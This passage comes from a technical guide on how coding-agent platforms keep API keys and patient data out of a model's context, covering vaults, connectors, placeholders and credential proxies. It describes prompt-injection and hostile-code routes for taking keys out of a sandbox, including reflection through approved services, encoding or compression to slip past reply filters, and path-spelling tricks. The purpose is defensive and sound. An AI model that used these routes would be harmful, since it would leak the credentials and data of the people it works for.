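Password managers can keep secrets out of plain-text files on disk. *1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI’s Codex* (Kromhout van der Meer and Menke, 2026) describes a connection through which Codex can create and list variable names but cannot get their values. The application reads the values from a `.env` file that 1Password mounts without writing them to disk, so a copy of the disk or a careless commit won't contain them. But the application receives the values, and Codex may have written that application. Unless something else prevents it, a `print` statement in the code would reveal them to the model.

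Auth0 argues that a secret can safely be on the same machine as an agent, and even in the same process, as long as it stays out of the context. This is right for an agent with a few fixed tools, such as one that only sends notifications, because it doesn't run code the model writes. A coding agent does, so a single line of that code could print a key from its environment into the context.

### Secrets that exist only during setup

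Some secrets are only needed before the agent starts. The clinic's project might use a private package, for example, and need a token to download it once. Codex cloud has a separate phase for this:

1. OpenAI starts a container with a copy of the repository.
2. The customer's setup script runs with internet access and the customer's secrets, and installs what the project needs.
3. Codex removes the secrets from the environment.
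4. The agent starts work, offline unless the customer has allowed internet access.

The settings have separate lists for secrets and environment variables, and the difference is easy to miss. OpenAI keeps environment variables set for the whole task, so a customer who enters the payment key as an environment variable gives the agent access to it.

Step 3 clears the environment but doesn't remove copies of a secret that the setup script saved to files. A variable that the script sets with `export` disappears, because the script runs in its own shell session. To make a variable last, OpenAI suggests adding it to `~/.bashrc`, a file of startup commands. If the script saves a secret there, the agent can read it. A leftover package token can be harder to notice, since package managers often keep tokens in a configuration file.

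Codex then saves the container for up to 12 hours so that later tasks start faster. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares that saved copy, so one person's leftover token could turn up in a colleague's task. OpenAI discards the copy when someone changes a secret in Codex, which limits how long a replaced token can stay there. Claude Code's cloud sessions reuse a similar snapshot of the disk for about seven days.

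Packages also run their install scripts during setup. In Codex cloud, these scripts can both read the secrets and reach the internet. A package like the malicious versions of Nx could steal a token before the agent starts, so the setup script should get only a token for downloading packages, not the payment key.

The two phases don't suit every project. *Codex best practices for persistent secrets* describes one user's program that calls other companies' models throughout its run and so needs its keys after setup ends.

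### Why Anthropic took its credentials out of the sandbox

Anthropic's Managed Agents began with the weak arrangement, in which everything ran in one container, and later moved to a stronger one. The first version was simple to build because the harness could edit files directly and the parts needed no interfaces between them. But generated code ran beside the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to get the credentials.

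In its April 2026 account, Anthropic rejects limiting what the container's tokens can do as the main defense. This remedy, though obvious, depends on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting better. The same account gives a harmless example of an assumption that stopped being true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as its context filled up, so Anthropic's engineers built resets into the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets were no longer needed.

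This argument is good but incomplete. A token that can only read one repository can't write to it, however clever the model is. The danger is misjudging what a permitted action makes possible, as with the download counters that Meged used to send out keys. OpenAI leaves a narrow token, the environment key, in the sandbox, which seems sound because the key can only connect an environment. Limits also matter for tokens kept outside the sandbox, since the agent can still have them used on its behalf. The security writer hi120ki notes in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that Anthropic's vault can't narrow a token's permissions. If a Slack token allows both reading channels and posting messages, the customer has to restrict it before storing it.

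In the second version, the harness runs outside the container and calls the container like any other tool. The session log has its own storage. Credentials are either attached to a resource, such as a repository, or kept in a vault. If a container fails, the harness reports an error to Claude, which can request a new container. If the harness fails, a new harness reads the log and continues from the last event.

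Anthropic reports that this change cut the wait for the model's first output by roughly 60% at the median and by more than 90% at the 95th percentile, which reflects the slowest sessions. In the old version, every session waited for a container, even if it never ran code. Now the model can start at once, and the harness requests a container only when Claude needs one. The gain comes from separating the model from the container. Hiding the credentials did not contribute to it, so these figures don't measure how hiding secrets would affect speed.

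Pluto Security (2026) found that the new sandbox still held a credential, a signed token that programs use to reach the internet through Anthropic's relay. The token was in the environment variables, where any program in the sandbox could read it. It would be little use if stolen because it wouldn't work from another container, but it listed every host the sandbox was allowed to contact, which would help an attacker looking for a way out.

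### Access attached to a repository

A coding agent needs to fetch the repository and push its changes. A platform can connect the repository when the sandbox starts, so that Git commands work without the agent handling a token. The token may still be readable in the sandbox, depending on how the platform makes the connection.

Accounts of Managed Agents differ on whether the repository's token enters the sandbox. Anthropic's engineers write that they use the token to copy the repository at startup and then wire it into the "git remote", the saved address that Git pushes to. Git can store a token inside that address in a plain text file called `.git/config`, which any program in the sandbox could open. hi120ki reads the passage as meaning that the token is embedded in the remote. According to a published copy of Anthropic's developer notes, *Managed Agents*, the token never enters the sandbox.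 Git commands go to a relay on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request has left the sandbox.

The developer notes are more specific and probably right, though both accounts could be true if the saved address points to the relay. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* doesn't settle this, because it states only that API responses omit the token. A customer can check by connecting a test repository with a disposable token and looking in `.git/config`.

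Anthropic says that in Claude Code's cloud sessions, Git in the sandbox has a weaker, single-purpose credential. According to its *Beyond permission prompts*, a relay checks this credential, confirms that the push goes to the session's own branch, and attaches the real GitHub token. Requests to GitHub's API can reach only the repositories attached to the session. Someone who stole the weaker credential would presumably face the same checks, because only the relay accepts it.

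A customer can undo this protection without noticing. GitHub's command-line program reads its token from a variable called `GH_TOKEN`. If the customer leaves it unset and the relay is handling authentication, the variable contains only the text `proxy-injected`. If the customer sets their own token, that token goes into the sandbox unchanged. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run `echo $GH_TOKEN` to find out which applies, but that command prints the variable, which puts any real token in the model's context. It would be safer to have Claude compare the variable with `proxy-injected` and print only yes or no.

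### Connectors

With a connector, the model names an action and a trusted service performs it. The service holds the key, so neither the model nor the sandbox needs it. In Managed Agents it works like this:

1. The customer stores a token in a vault, say for Slack. Anthropic's API accepts the value but never returns it, according to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*.
2. The customer names the vault when starting a session.
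3. Claude calls one of the Slack connector's tools, with the channel and the message.
4. A relay outside the sandbox identifies the session, finds the credential that matches the connector's address, and makes the call.
5. The result goes back to Claude.

The harness doesn't receive the token either. Pluto Security calls this the platform's strongest security property, because an attacker who has taken over Claude's reasoning can misuse its tools but can't steal the token. The protection covers only secrets stored in the vault, not keys that a customer puts in ordinary variables, files or prompts.

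Customers can also write their own connectors, which Anthropic calls custom tools. When Claude calls one, the session pauses while the customer's own application carries out the action and sends back the result. Auth0's example shows that keeping a key from the model takes only a small change. In the bad version, a tool for sending notifications takes the server key, the device and the message as inputs. In the corrected version, the model supplies only the device and the message, and the program behind the tool then fetches the key. Baig and colleagues made the same kind of change when they removed the hotel argument.

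The clinic's builder could give the model a tool called `charge_deposit(booking_id)`. The program behind it would look up the amount and charge it using the payment key. The model couldn't choose the amount or issue a refund through this tool, though the key itself allows both. Whoever writes the program must be careful because, as Pluto Security warns, a custom tool runs outside the sandbox with the application's own privileges, and a hijacked agent can send it hostile inputs.

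### Placeholders

A connector handles the model's tool calls, but it doesn't help an ordinary program that reads its key from an environment variable, as the two-line deposit test does. When Managed Agents launched, Anthropic had no safe way to run such programs. *Managed Agents* lists the Amazon, Google and Stripe command-line tools among those that couldn't authenticate from the sandbox, and advises customers to use a connector or a custom tool instead.

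Anthropic later closed part of this gap by letting vaults hold environment variables. The variable in the sandbox contains a placeholder, and Anthropic attaches the real key as a request leaves, only for requests to domains the customer has approved, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. The deposit test would run unchanged because it sends the key exactly as received. If the model added `print(key)`, it would see only the placeholder. Amazon's command-line tool would still fail because it uses the key to calculate a signature for each request, and Anthropic warns that a signature calculated from the placeholder is invalid.

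Google's managed agents for the Gemini API support the same design. In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, Schmid (2026) sets `GH_TOKEN` to the word "dummy" so that GitHub's program will start, and a relay replaces it with the real token in outgoing requests. OpenAI advises customers of its Agents API to route requests through a similar relay where they can, and in its example the customer has to set up the relay.

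Placeholders and connectors hide a secret's value equally well, but they differ in how much the agent can do with the secret. A program with a placeholder for the clinic's payment key can make any request that the key permits at the payment provider, including refunds. A connector allows only the actions someone has built into it, so it leaves an attacker less to misuse. Placeholders are easier to adopt, though, because many existing programs work with them.

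### Test keys and synthetic data

The surest way to protect a real secret is to develop without it. Payment companies issue test keys that work only with fake cards, and the clinic's agent can use a test key to build and test the whole deposit page. Developers often add a `.env.example` file, which lists the variables the app needs with dummy values. Claude Code Lab's *Claude Code Secrets Management* recommends letting the agent read that file but not the real `.env` file.

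The same approach works for data. OpenSAFELY, a research service, let scientists study the records of millions of patients in England during the COVID-19 pandemic without seeing them. They wrote their programs against randomly generated records with the same structure as the real ones. The programs then ran where the real records were stored, and the scientists received only results that someone had checked for identifying information.

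### Code written from metadata alone

In *Metadata-Driven AI*, Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026) use a language model in place of the researcher and give it a description of the data instead of dummy records. Their method extends text-to-SQL, an older method in which a model writes a database query after seeing only the names and types of the columns. Likewise, to build the drag-and-drop calendar, the clinic's agent needs to know that the appointments table has a start time, but it doesn't need to see any appointments.

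Their main example is a public table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals. The user asks which five species caused the most damage, and the method takes four steps:

1. A program on the user's machine describes the table. It gives each column's type, the range of its numbers, and the full list of values if there are only a few. For other text it gives the number of distinct values and three examples.
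2. The model receives the description and the question, and writes a short program.
3. The program runs on the real table. It finds that Canada geese cost the most, at $15.4 million over 190 strikes. The user sees the answer, and the model doesn't.
4. The user's machine saves the program, which can process next year's reports without the model.

The description is 4,018 bytes long, about 1/300 the size of the 1.2-megabyte table. The program reads every row, but it runs in an isolated part of the browser page with no direct network access. If it needs an outside service, a relay holds the service's key and makes the call.

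A small description can still contain private facts. If the clinic used the same rules, the description would give the model three real names from the patient column and might include every recorded reason for a visit. The clinic would have to suppress those values, and Pawlak and colleagues allow for this with descriptions that contain only column names and types. They acknowledge that this gives the model less information to work with.

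Errors are harder to handle, because a coding agent normally fixes its program by reading error messages, which can quote the record that caused the error. In Pawlak and colleagues' software, only syntax errors go back to the model automatically. Logs and sample results also go back if the surrounding application allows it, and the software doesn't yet redact them. The method also doesn't work for tasks that require the model to read the data, such as summarizing a doctor's notes.

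### What each design protects

Most of these designs protect a secret only while the agent is building the app. The finished booking page normally gets the live payment key as an environment variable, however secure the sandbox was. Keeping the key from the hostile calendar library would require the clinic's backend to have a separate payment service make the charge, or the hosting company to run the live app with a placeholder too. The last column of the table assumes that the live app needs the secret.

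| Design | Does the value reach the model's context? | Does it reach the sandbox? | Does it reach the deployed app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore file | Yes, if a command prints the file | Yes | Yes |
| Redaction | Only in a form the filter misses | Yes | Yes |
| Variable name | Yes, if a program prints it | Yes | Yes |
| Setup-only secret | Only if setup leaves a copy | During setup, and afterward in any copy | Yes |
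| Repository connected through a relay | No | No, but a weaker credential may | The app doesn't need it |
| Connector | No | No | No, if the app also leaves the call to a trusted service |
| Placeholder | No | No | No, if the app also runs behind a relay |
| Test key | The test key may | Only the test key | Yes, the live key |
| Code from metadata (protects data) | A few real values may | Yes, where the program runs | Yes |

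## How does a credential proxy work, and where does it break?

The relay behind the placeholders in Anthropic's vaults and Google's managed agents is a credential proxy. The design is older than coding agents. *Tokenized Tokens*, a 2023 post by the hosting company Fly.io, describes a proxy that kept other companies' access tokens away from Fly.io's main web application. The application held only encrypted tokens and sent them with its requests, and the proxy decrypted each token and put it in the right part of the request. In February 2026 Deno, a company that makes tools for running JavaScript, launched a sandbox for AI-generated code that used placeholders instead. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Deno Sandbox*, called the placeholder system the sandbox's best feature and noted that Fly.io's proxy follows the same pattern.

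### One deposit request

Suppose the clinic's booking page runs in a sandbox behind such a proxy. A patient books an appointment, and the page's backend code charges the deposit:

1. The code reads `STRIPE_SECRET_KEY` and gets a placeholder. It puts the placeholder in the `Authorization` header, the part of a web request where most services expect a key.
2. The request leaves the sandbox. The platform's network sends all web traffic to the proxy, so the code needs no special settings.
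3. The proxy decrypts the request. HTTPS normally encrypts a request all the way to the payment provider, so the proxy answers in the provider's place, with a certificate it has made for the provider's name. The code accepts this certificate because the platform has told the sandbox to trust the authority that signed it.
4. The proxy checks that the payment key is approved for this destination.
5. It replaces the placeholder with the real key.
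6. It opens a second encrypted connection, this time to the payment provider, and checks the provider's own certificate.
7. It sends the request.
8. It searches the reply for the key, puts the placeholder back wherever it finds a match, and returns the reply to the code.

For a single secret, the proxy's program could be as short as this:

```python
def handle(host, request):
    auth = request.headers["Authorization"]
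    if host in APPROVED_HOSTS:
        request.headers["Authorization"] = auth.replace(PLACEHOLDER, REAL_KEY)
    server = connect_and_check_certificate(host)
    reply = server.send(request)
    return reply.replace(REAL_KEY, PLACEHOLDER)
```

If the hostile calendar library sends the placeholder to a stranger's server, that host isn't in `APPROVED_HOSTS`, and the stranger receives a meaningless string.

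The authority in step 3 needs protection, because anyone with its private key could impersonate any website to the sandboxes that trust it. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a separate, temporary authority for each sandbox, with the authority's private key kept in a process outside the sandbox.

Step 6, the certificate check, protects against code that redirects a request to the wrong machine. Hostile code may be able to change the sandbox's list of addresses so that the payment provider's name points to an attacker's machine. A proxy that checked only the name and then connected to the address the sandbox supplied would send the attacker the key. The attacker can't get a valid certificate for the provider's name, so the check fails and the proxy doesn't send the key. microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets*, a post about an open-source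 sandbox, includes this check in its example policy. Plain HTTP has no certificates, which is a good reason to add secrets only to HTTPS requests, as Docker's proxy does.

The list in step 4 is separate from the sandbox's egress control. By default, Deno's sandbox lets code contact any host, but each secret has its own list of hosts that may receive it. In Anthropic's vaults, a customer can set a secret's hosts to "unrestricted". Any code in the sandbox could then send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would send the real key there. Anthropic strongly recommends using a host list instead, and Fly.io added host lists to its own design to close the same hole. A wildcard can be just as dangerous if it covers a domain where anyone can rent a machine, like azure.com in the Codex test.

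Redirects can also expose a key. If an approved host returns a redirect and the proxy itself follows it, the proxy may send the real key to an unapproved host. dvergr's *Boundary secret injection*, the documentation of a small open-source project, lists protection against this as still to be added.

### Adding a header or replacing a placeholder

Steps 1 and 5 describe placeholder replacement. The main alternative is header injection, in which the customer writes a rule such as "for the payment provider, set `Authorization` to this key". The proxy then sets that header, overwriting any value the code put there.

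With header injection, the customer's rule, not the code, sets where in the request the key goes. Overwriting the header also blocks one attack described earlier, in which injected instructions told Claude Cowork to upload files with the attacker's API key. The proxy would replace the attacker's key with the customer's, so the files would go to the customer's account. A proxy that only replaces placeholders would let the attacker's key through.

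Header injection is less convenient for ordinary programs. Many won't start without a key, so the customer has to set a dummy value anyway. If an app uses two accounts at the same service, the rule also has to distinguish between them. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, lets a rule match on the request's path or on another header. Placeholders avoid this problem because each key has its own placeholder.

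Placeholders also work with services that require the key in an unusual place. For Telegram, for example, a bot's token must go inside the web address. NVIDIA's *Providers*, part of the documentation for its agent sandbox OpenShell, shows the proxy replacing a placeholder there. The drawback is that the code chooses where the placeholder goes.

Five products show the range. Deno's *Security* last changed on January 28, 2026, and Cloudflare published its post on April 13. The pages from E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, from Anthropic, and from Docker (Docker's *Manage credentials*) have no date, so the table gives a day in 2026 on which each one read this way:

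| Product | Date | How the key gets in | Where it can go | What leaves if the proxy doesn't add the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deno Sandbox | January 28 | Placeholder | Requests to approved hosts | The placeholder |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | April 13 | Header, added by code the customer writes | Whatever that code allows | Whatever that code allows |
| E2B | September 8 | Header, added by a rule | The header named in the rule | The request without that header |
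| Anthropic's vaults | November 26 | Placeholder | Headers and body, unless the customer chooses one | The placeholder |
| Docker Sandboxes | December 3 | Header for services with a ready-made rule, placeholder for others | Specific headers | The placeholder |

Docker's entry applies to sandboxes on a user's own computer, since its cloud sandboxes have separate settings.

The last column matters when, for example, a customer misspells a secret's name. E2B's proxy sends the request anyway, without the header. The key is safe, but the customer sees only a login error from the other service and has to work out the cause. OpenShell refuses any request with a placeholder it can't resolve, which makes the mistake obvious.

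Blocking every request that contains a stray placeholder would break ordinary work, though. Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* points out that an agent in the sandbox often quotes its own environment variables, including the placeholders, in the conversation it sends to the model. The proxy in Varlock, a tool for managing an app's secrets, normally leaves such placeholders alone and records them. microsandbox lets the customer choose between passing the placeholder on, blocking the request and shutting down the sandbox. It recommends shutdown when an install script in a release build tries to send a publishing token to an unknown host, because nobody should trust anything the build produces after that.

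### When an approved service returns the key

Deno's launch post introduced placeholders under the heading "Secrets That Can't Be Stolen". That is true of the post's example attack, in which code sends the placeholder to an unapproved site. But code can still steal the key if an approved site sends it back. This is the reflection problem, and it can happen with any approved site that stores or repeats what it receives.

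Suppose the clinic's proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears. Hostile code creates a customer record at the payment provider with the placeholder as the customer's name. The destination is approved, so the proxy swaps in the real key, and the provider saves the key as the customer's name. The code then requests the record and reads the key in the reply. Although both requests went to the approved provider, the code now has the key and can send it out by any of the routes described earlier.

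Alibaba Cloud's setup guide *Configure credential injection for Agent Sandbox egress traffic*, as it stood on December 2, 2026, includes a test that demonstrates reflection. The customer approves httpbin.org, a public website that repeats back the headers it receives, and sends it a fake token from inside the sandbox. The expected reply contains the real API key. Alibaba tells customers to use a different address in production, so this isn't a flaw in a live service. But the proxy in the test replaces only one header, and the key still reaches the sandbox, so limiting replacement to headers doesn't protect the key if the service repeats them. The test address also uses plain HTTP, so the key presumably crosses the internet unencrypted.

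A key can leak without returning to the sandbox. Varlock gives the example of an approved email service. Hostile code submits an email with the placeholder in its text, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key, and the service delivers the key to the attacker's inbox.

Reflection can also happen without an attacker. Suppose an agent in the sandbox prints the placeholder for its own model key while investigating an error. Each later call to the model includes that output in the request body. A proxy that replaces placeholders in bodies would insert the real key, because the model's host is approved to receive it, and the model would then read the key.

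### Limits on where the key can go

One fix is to replace placeholders only where a service needs the key. Docker tightened its proxy this way in stages. On May 31, 2026, Docker's *Credentials* still described replacement anywhere in a request, including the body. By June 9, Docker's *sbx secret set-custom* described replacement in headers only. The December documentation describes replacement only in headers the user names or in a default list of headers.

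Products still differ on whether they replace placeholders in request bodies. Novita, a cloud company, replaces them only in headers, and microsandbox replaces them in bodies and address parameters only if the customer turns that on. BoxLite's *secrets and security* and Blaxel's *Proxy secrets injection* both describe replacement in bodies. OpenShell has moved toward body replacement, the opposite direction from Docker. In May NVIDIA wrote that OpenShell's proxy did not modify request bodies, but by September customers could turn on replacement for a chosen service, because some services expect a key in the body.

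Anthropic's default is easy to get wrong. If the customer doesn't specify a location when storing a secret, the proxy replaces the placeholder in both headers and body. If the customer turns on headers without mentioning the body, the proxy replaces it only in headers. Headers alone would have been the safer default, since Anthropic notes that most services read the key from a header. It describes the body as the broader exposure because agents often build it from the content they are working on.

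Limiting replacement to headers stops the customer-record attack but still lets the code choose the header. Many services accept a request ID in a header and repeat it in the reply, so hostile code could put the placeholder there and read the key in the reply. To reduce this risk, Varlock by default excludes headers that services commonly log or pass on, such as the one that identifies the browser. It also allows only one replacement across all the others, so a request with the placeholder in two of them gets an error. But the code could still leave `Authorization` empty and use its one replacement on the request ID. The service would probably reject the request as unauthenticated, and the rejection might contain the ID. Naming the one header that may carry the key prevents this.

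When a service needs the key in the request body, Varlock requires the customer to name the field, such as `client_secret`. The proxy blocks the request if the placeholder also appears in another field.

A proxy can also limit the paths and methods that a key works with. The path is the part of the web address after the host, and the method is the type of request, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it. For the clinic, a rule could allow the key only on POST requests that create a deposit. Hostile code then couldn't create or read customer records, or issue refunds. The rule alone doesn't stop reflection, because the deposit may have a description field that the provider includes in its reply. It works well only if the proxy also limits replacement to a single header.

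Path rules must also handle different spellings of the same path. If a rule blocks `/v1/refunds/`, a simple text comparison misses `/v1/charges/../refunds/`, in which `..` means "go up one level". It also misses `/v1/%72efunds/`, because `%72` is another way to write the letter r. Varlock's proxy converts each path to a standard form, checks it against the rules, and sends that same form to the payment provider. It rejects paths that different servers might interpret differently. A change in capitalization can still bypass a blocking rule if the provider ignores case and the rule doesn't. A list of allowed paths is safer than a list of blocked ones because the proxy then rejects unexpected spellings.

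Some services can't be divided up this way. In GraphQL, a common style of API, programs usually send every operation as a POST to the same address, so a proxy would have to read the request body to tell a deposit from a refund.

### Cleaning the reply

Step 8 is the last chance to catch a returned key. Docker's filter for custom secrets looks for the key in its original form and in three encodings that services often use: JSON escapes, percent-encoding (as in `%72` above) and base64, which rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. As with redaction, a key in another form can get through. Suppose the key is `pay_7Qm2Xp9w`, much shorter than a real one:

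| What the service returns | Example | Would a search for the exact key find it? | Would Docker's filter find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key unchanged | `pay_7Qm2Xp9w` | Yes | Yes |
| The key in base64 | `cGF5XzdRbTJYcDl3` | No | Yes |
| `a:` and the key, together in base64 | `YTpwYXlfN1FtMlhwOXc=` | No | Only if it allows for text in front of the key |
| The key split between two fields | `pay_7Q` and `m2Xp9w` | No | No |
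| The key backwards | `w9pX2mQ7_yap` | No | Not one of the forms it lists |

The third row looks nothing like the second because base64 encodes three bytes at a time, so the two extra characters shift every group that follows.

Hostile code in the sandbox never has the key, so it would need the service to transform it. dvergr argues that a single cleaning step is complete because the agent never holds the real value. This argument fails if the service changes the key before returning it. A spreadsheet service can split or reverse text with a formula, and a language model can do either on request. If the proxy replaces placeholders with the real key in the body of a request to a model, code could ask the model to spell out the string with a space after each character, and the filter would not match the result.

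Compression is an even simpler way around some filters. A program can ask a server to compress its reply, and the key's characters then no longer appear in the data. Varlock cleans only uncompressed text replies of up to 2 MB and lets the rest through unchanged. Code in the sandbox can request compression, so it can in effect switch the cleaning off. Varlock's developers acknowledge this and treat cleaning as an extra precaution, not a security boundary.

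Docker is stricter. For requests that contain a custom secret, its proxy returns an error if the reply uses a compression format it doesn't support. It also refuses partial replies, which programs normally use for tasks such as resuming a download, but which hostile code could use to fetch half of the key at a time. Even so, Docker warns that filtering can't guarantee that a secret stays hidden, and that it can make a reply unreadable to the program that requested it. Custom secrets must be at least eight characters long, presumably because a shorter value would match too much unrelated text.

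Like redaction, cleaning responses mainly helps against accidents, such as a service repeating the request's headers in an error message. Protection against hostile code has to come mostly from limits on where the key can be sent.

### Requests that need a signature

Some services never receive the secret at all. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, gives each customer a secret key, and the customer's program uses it to calculate a signature for every request. Amazon has its own copy of the key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The calculation is built on HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message to produce a short code, which nobody can produce without the key:

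```text
k1 = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, date)
k2 = HMAC(k1, region)
k3 = HMAC(k2, service)
k4 = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
signature = HMAC(k4, summary of the request)
```

The summary covers the method, path, chosen headers and usually a hash of the body. A signature made with a placeholder instead of the secret is invalid, which is why Amazon's command-line tool fails with Anthropic's vaults. The proxy can't fix the signature by replacing the placeholder with the secret, because neither appears in the request.

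OpenShell solves this by having the proxy sign the request again, according to NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* as it stood on July 27, 2026. The program in the sandbox signs the request with placeholder keys. The proxy then removes that signature, calculates a new one with the real keys and forwards the request. The customer tells the proxy which Amazon service the request is for, and the proxy can usually work out the region from the host name.

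The request body causes most of the problems, because the signature travels in a header ahead of the body, but the proxy needs the whole body to calculate its hash. The proxy therefore has to hold the body in memory, and OpenShell rejects bodies over 10 MiB in this mode. For larger uploads, the customer can have the proxy sign only the headers and pass the body through. The signature then doesn't cover the file, although HTTPS still protects it in transit.

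OpenShell also can't handle uploads that the program signs piece by piece. The proxy can't reproduce each piece's signature, so NVIDIA advises signing only the headers here too. Customers also can't combine signing with placeholder replacement in the body for the same service.

Alibaba's proxy doesn't recognize the older signatures used by Alibaba's storage service or the special ones used by its logging service. LangChain's proxy signs requests to Amazon and logs in to Google's cloud, but Google client libraries that search for credentials in the standard way find none in the sandbox. Only Google's command-line tool and direct HTTPS requests work with Google's cloud.

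When signing works, it protects the secret better than replacement does. The payment provider in the earlier example could return the clinic's key because it had received the key. A service that gets only a signature can't return the secret, and a returned signature is valid only for the request it covers. Varlock's proxy can also calculate HMAC signatures for other services, such as cryptocurrency exchanges, if the customer specifies which parts of the request to sign.

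Signing at the proxy doesn't help when the signed result never passes through it. For example, apps often create a signed link that lets someone download one private file, and they compute the signature without contacting Amazon. If the clinic's code did this with placeholder keys, the patient would get a link that doesn't work.

### What doesn't fit

The clinic's database password is the most important secret that most of these proxies can't hide. Programs usually connect to PostgreSQL using its own protocol, not HTTP, and LangChain's proxy passes those connections through unchanged. Replacing a placeholder wouldn't be enough, because modern PostgreSQL logins send a proof calculated from the password instead of the password itself. A proxy would have to log in to the database on the program's behalf. Some hosted databases, including Supabase, also accept HTTPS requests with a key in a header,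 which a credential proxy can handle. Otherwise the clinic needs a connector, or it has to give the code a real password for an account with limited permissions.

The same problem has a better solution for SSH, which programmers use to log in to remote machines and push code. Docker forwards signature requests to a program on the user's own computer that holds the private key, so code in the sandbox can get a signature but can't copy the key.

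A WebSocket connection begins as an ordinary web request and then stays open for messages in both directions. A proxy can add a key to the opening request, but many don't inspect the messages that follow. Discord's chat bots, for example, send their token in the first message after the connection opens. A proxy that doesn't inspect messages would pass on the placeholder, and Discord would refuse the login. OpenShell can now replace placeholders in text WebSocket messages if the customer turns this on, but not in binary ones. Docker's filter doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, so a service could return a key through one.

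Some programs reject the proxy's certificate in step 3. A program with a pinned certificate accepts only the certificate or authority its developers built in, as a defense against this kind of interception. LangChain warns that such programs can fail behind its proxy. The customer can turn off pinning if the program allows it. The customer can also exempt the host from interception, but then the proxy can't insert the key. Programs that keep their own list of trusted authorities can also reject the proxy's certificate, though platforms can often fix that with a setting. The proxy must also trust the certificates of a company's internal servers, and adding the company's authority inside the sandbox doesn't change what the proxy trusts.

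With Basic authentication, an older login method, the program joins a username and password and encodes them together in base64, so a proxy that searches for the placeholder as plain text won't find it. OpenShell's proxy decodes the header, replaces the placeholder and encodes the result again. Varlock's proxy writes the whole header itself and also checks replies for the encoded credentials.

Login exchanges can leave a real credential in the sandbox even when the proxy works as designed. In one common exchange, a program sends a long-lived secret to a login service and receives a temporary access token. Anthropic's proxy hides the secret on the way out, but the token comes back in plain text, and any code in the sandbox can read it. Removing known secrets from the reply wouldn't catch the token, because it is new. Anthropic advises customers to perform the exchange themselves and store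 the resulting token in the vault. Docker's proxy gives the sandbox a stand-in for the token in exchanges it manages, though a setting can turn this off. Fly.io built a second service in 2023 that carried out the exchange and returned the token encrypted for the proxy.

A proxy also can't hide a secret that the app must use on its own machine. When a deposit goes through, the payment provider may send the booking page a signed message, which the page verifies with a shared secret. Because the app does this check itself, on an incoming request, a placeholder would make every genuine message look forged. The clinic has to give its backend the real secret or have a separate service check the messages first.

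## What can still go wrong when the secret is hidden?

Even if the clinic's credential proxy always keeps the payment key out of the sandbox and the live app, the hostile calendar library can still issue a refund by sending the placeholder.

Hiding the key still helps, because code behind a proxy can use the key only while it runs there, and every request passes through the proxy, where the platform can log, limit or refuse it. How much this protects the key depends on what the platform checks.

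### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a similar failure from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler wrote debugging notes to any file the user named. So that it could record usage statistics, the compiler also had permission to write to the directory that held both the statistics file and the billing records. A user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the notes replaced the billing records.

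The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy blames this rather than any single piece of code. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a thing and permits its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file without already having one.

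The clinic's proxy is in the same position as the compiler. It gets its key from the clinic and its requests from the sandbox, and it can't distinguish a request that serves the receptionist from one that serves a stranger. A capability for this job would be a token that can be used only once, to charge the deposit for one booking. The `charge_deposit` connector described earlier comes close, since it provides no way to request a refund.

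### Data that has to enter the sandbox

The library could also request a list of past payments from the payment provider. The response would bring patients' names into the sandbox, and no proxy treats those as secrets. Often the sandbox already contains patient data. For example, if the receptionist asks why some patients have two bookings at the same time, the agent needs the real appointment data to find out, so a successful prompt injection can reach that data too.

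Hiding the database password forces a thief to take the records out through the sandbox, but all five megabytes in the earlier example would fit in a single upload.

The model's provider also receives everything in the context, by design. Podala Narasimha lists this among the risks that remain after all the controls in his framework are applied, and suggests addressing it with contracts, rules on where data may be stored, and keeping sensitive material out of the context.

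### A test of one vault

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tried to measure what a vault protects. They work for Corvic AI and tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, which uses connectors like those described earlier. They describe a leak as a chain of five stages:

1. Introduction: someone puts a reusable secret in a message, prompt, source file or tool setting.
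2. Propagation: logs, memory, generated code and error messages copy it.
3. Trigger: a prompt injection, a malicious tool or a model error leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. Execution: the secret's permissions allow the agent to read, delete, publish or spend.
5. Persistence: a long-lived secret keeps working outside the original session.

A vault can eliminate the first two stages by keeping the secret out of the agent's surroundings, so there is nothing there to copy. Kenney and colleagues argue that a vault alone doesn't address the last two, execution and persistence, since an agent without a key can still order a destructive action. That argument fits execution better than persistence, because a thief can't keep using a key that never leaves the vault.

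On September 27, 2026, they ran two experiments from inside the product's sandbox. One used a connector to FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other a connector to GitHub. They wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance. The GitHub connector worked: a request for the user's account details succeeded, although the code that sent it contained no key. The researchers then searched for the key:

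- None of the 20 environment variables contained anything that looked like a key, and neither did the process's environment file.
- None of the 12 common credential files they tried existed.
- Three public sites that repeat back the headers they receive showed no key.
- OpenAI's API, which neither connector covered, replied that the request had no credentials.
- Requests to Amazon's and Google's metadata services timed out after six seconds.

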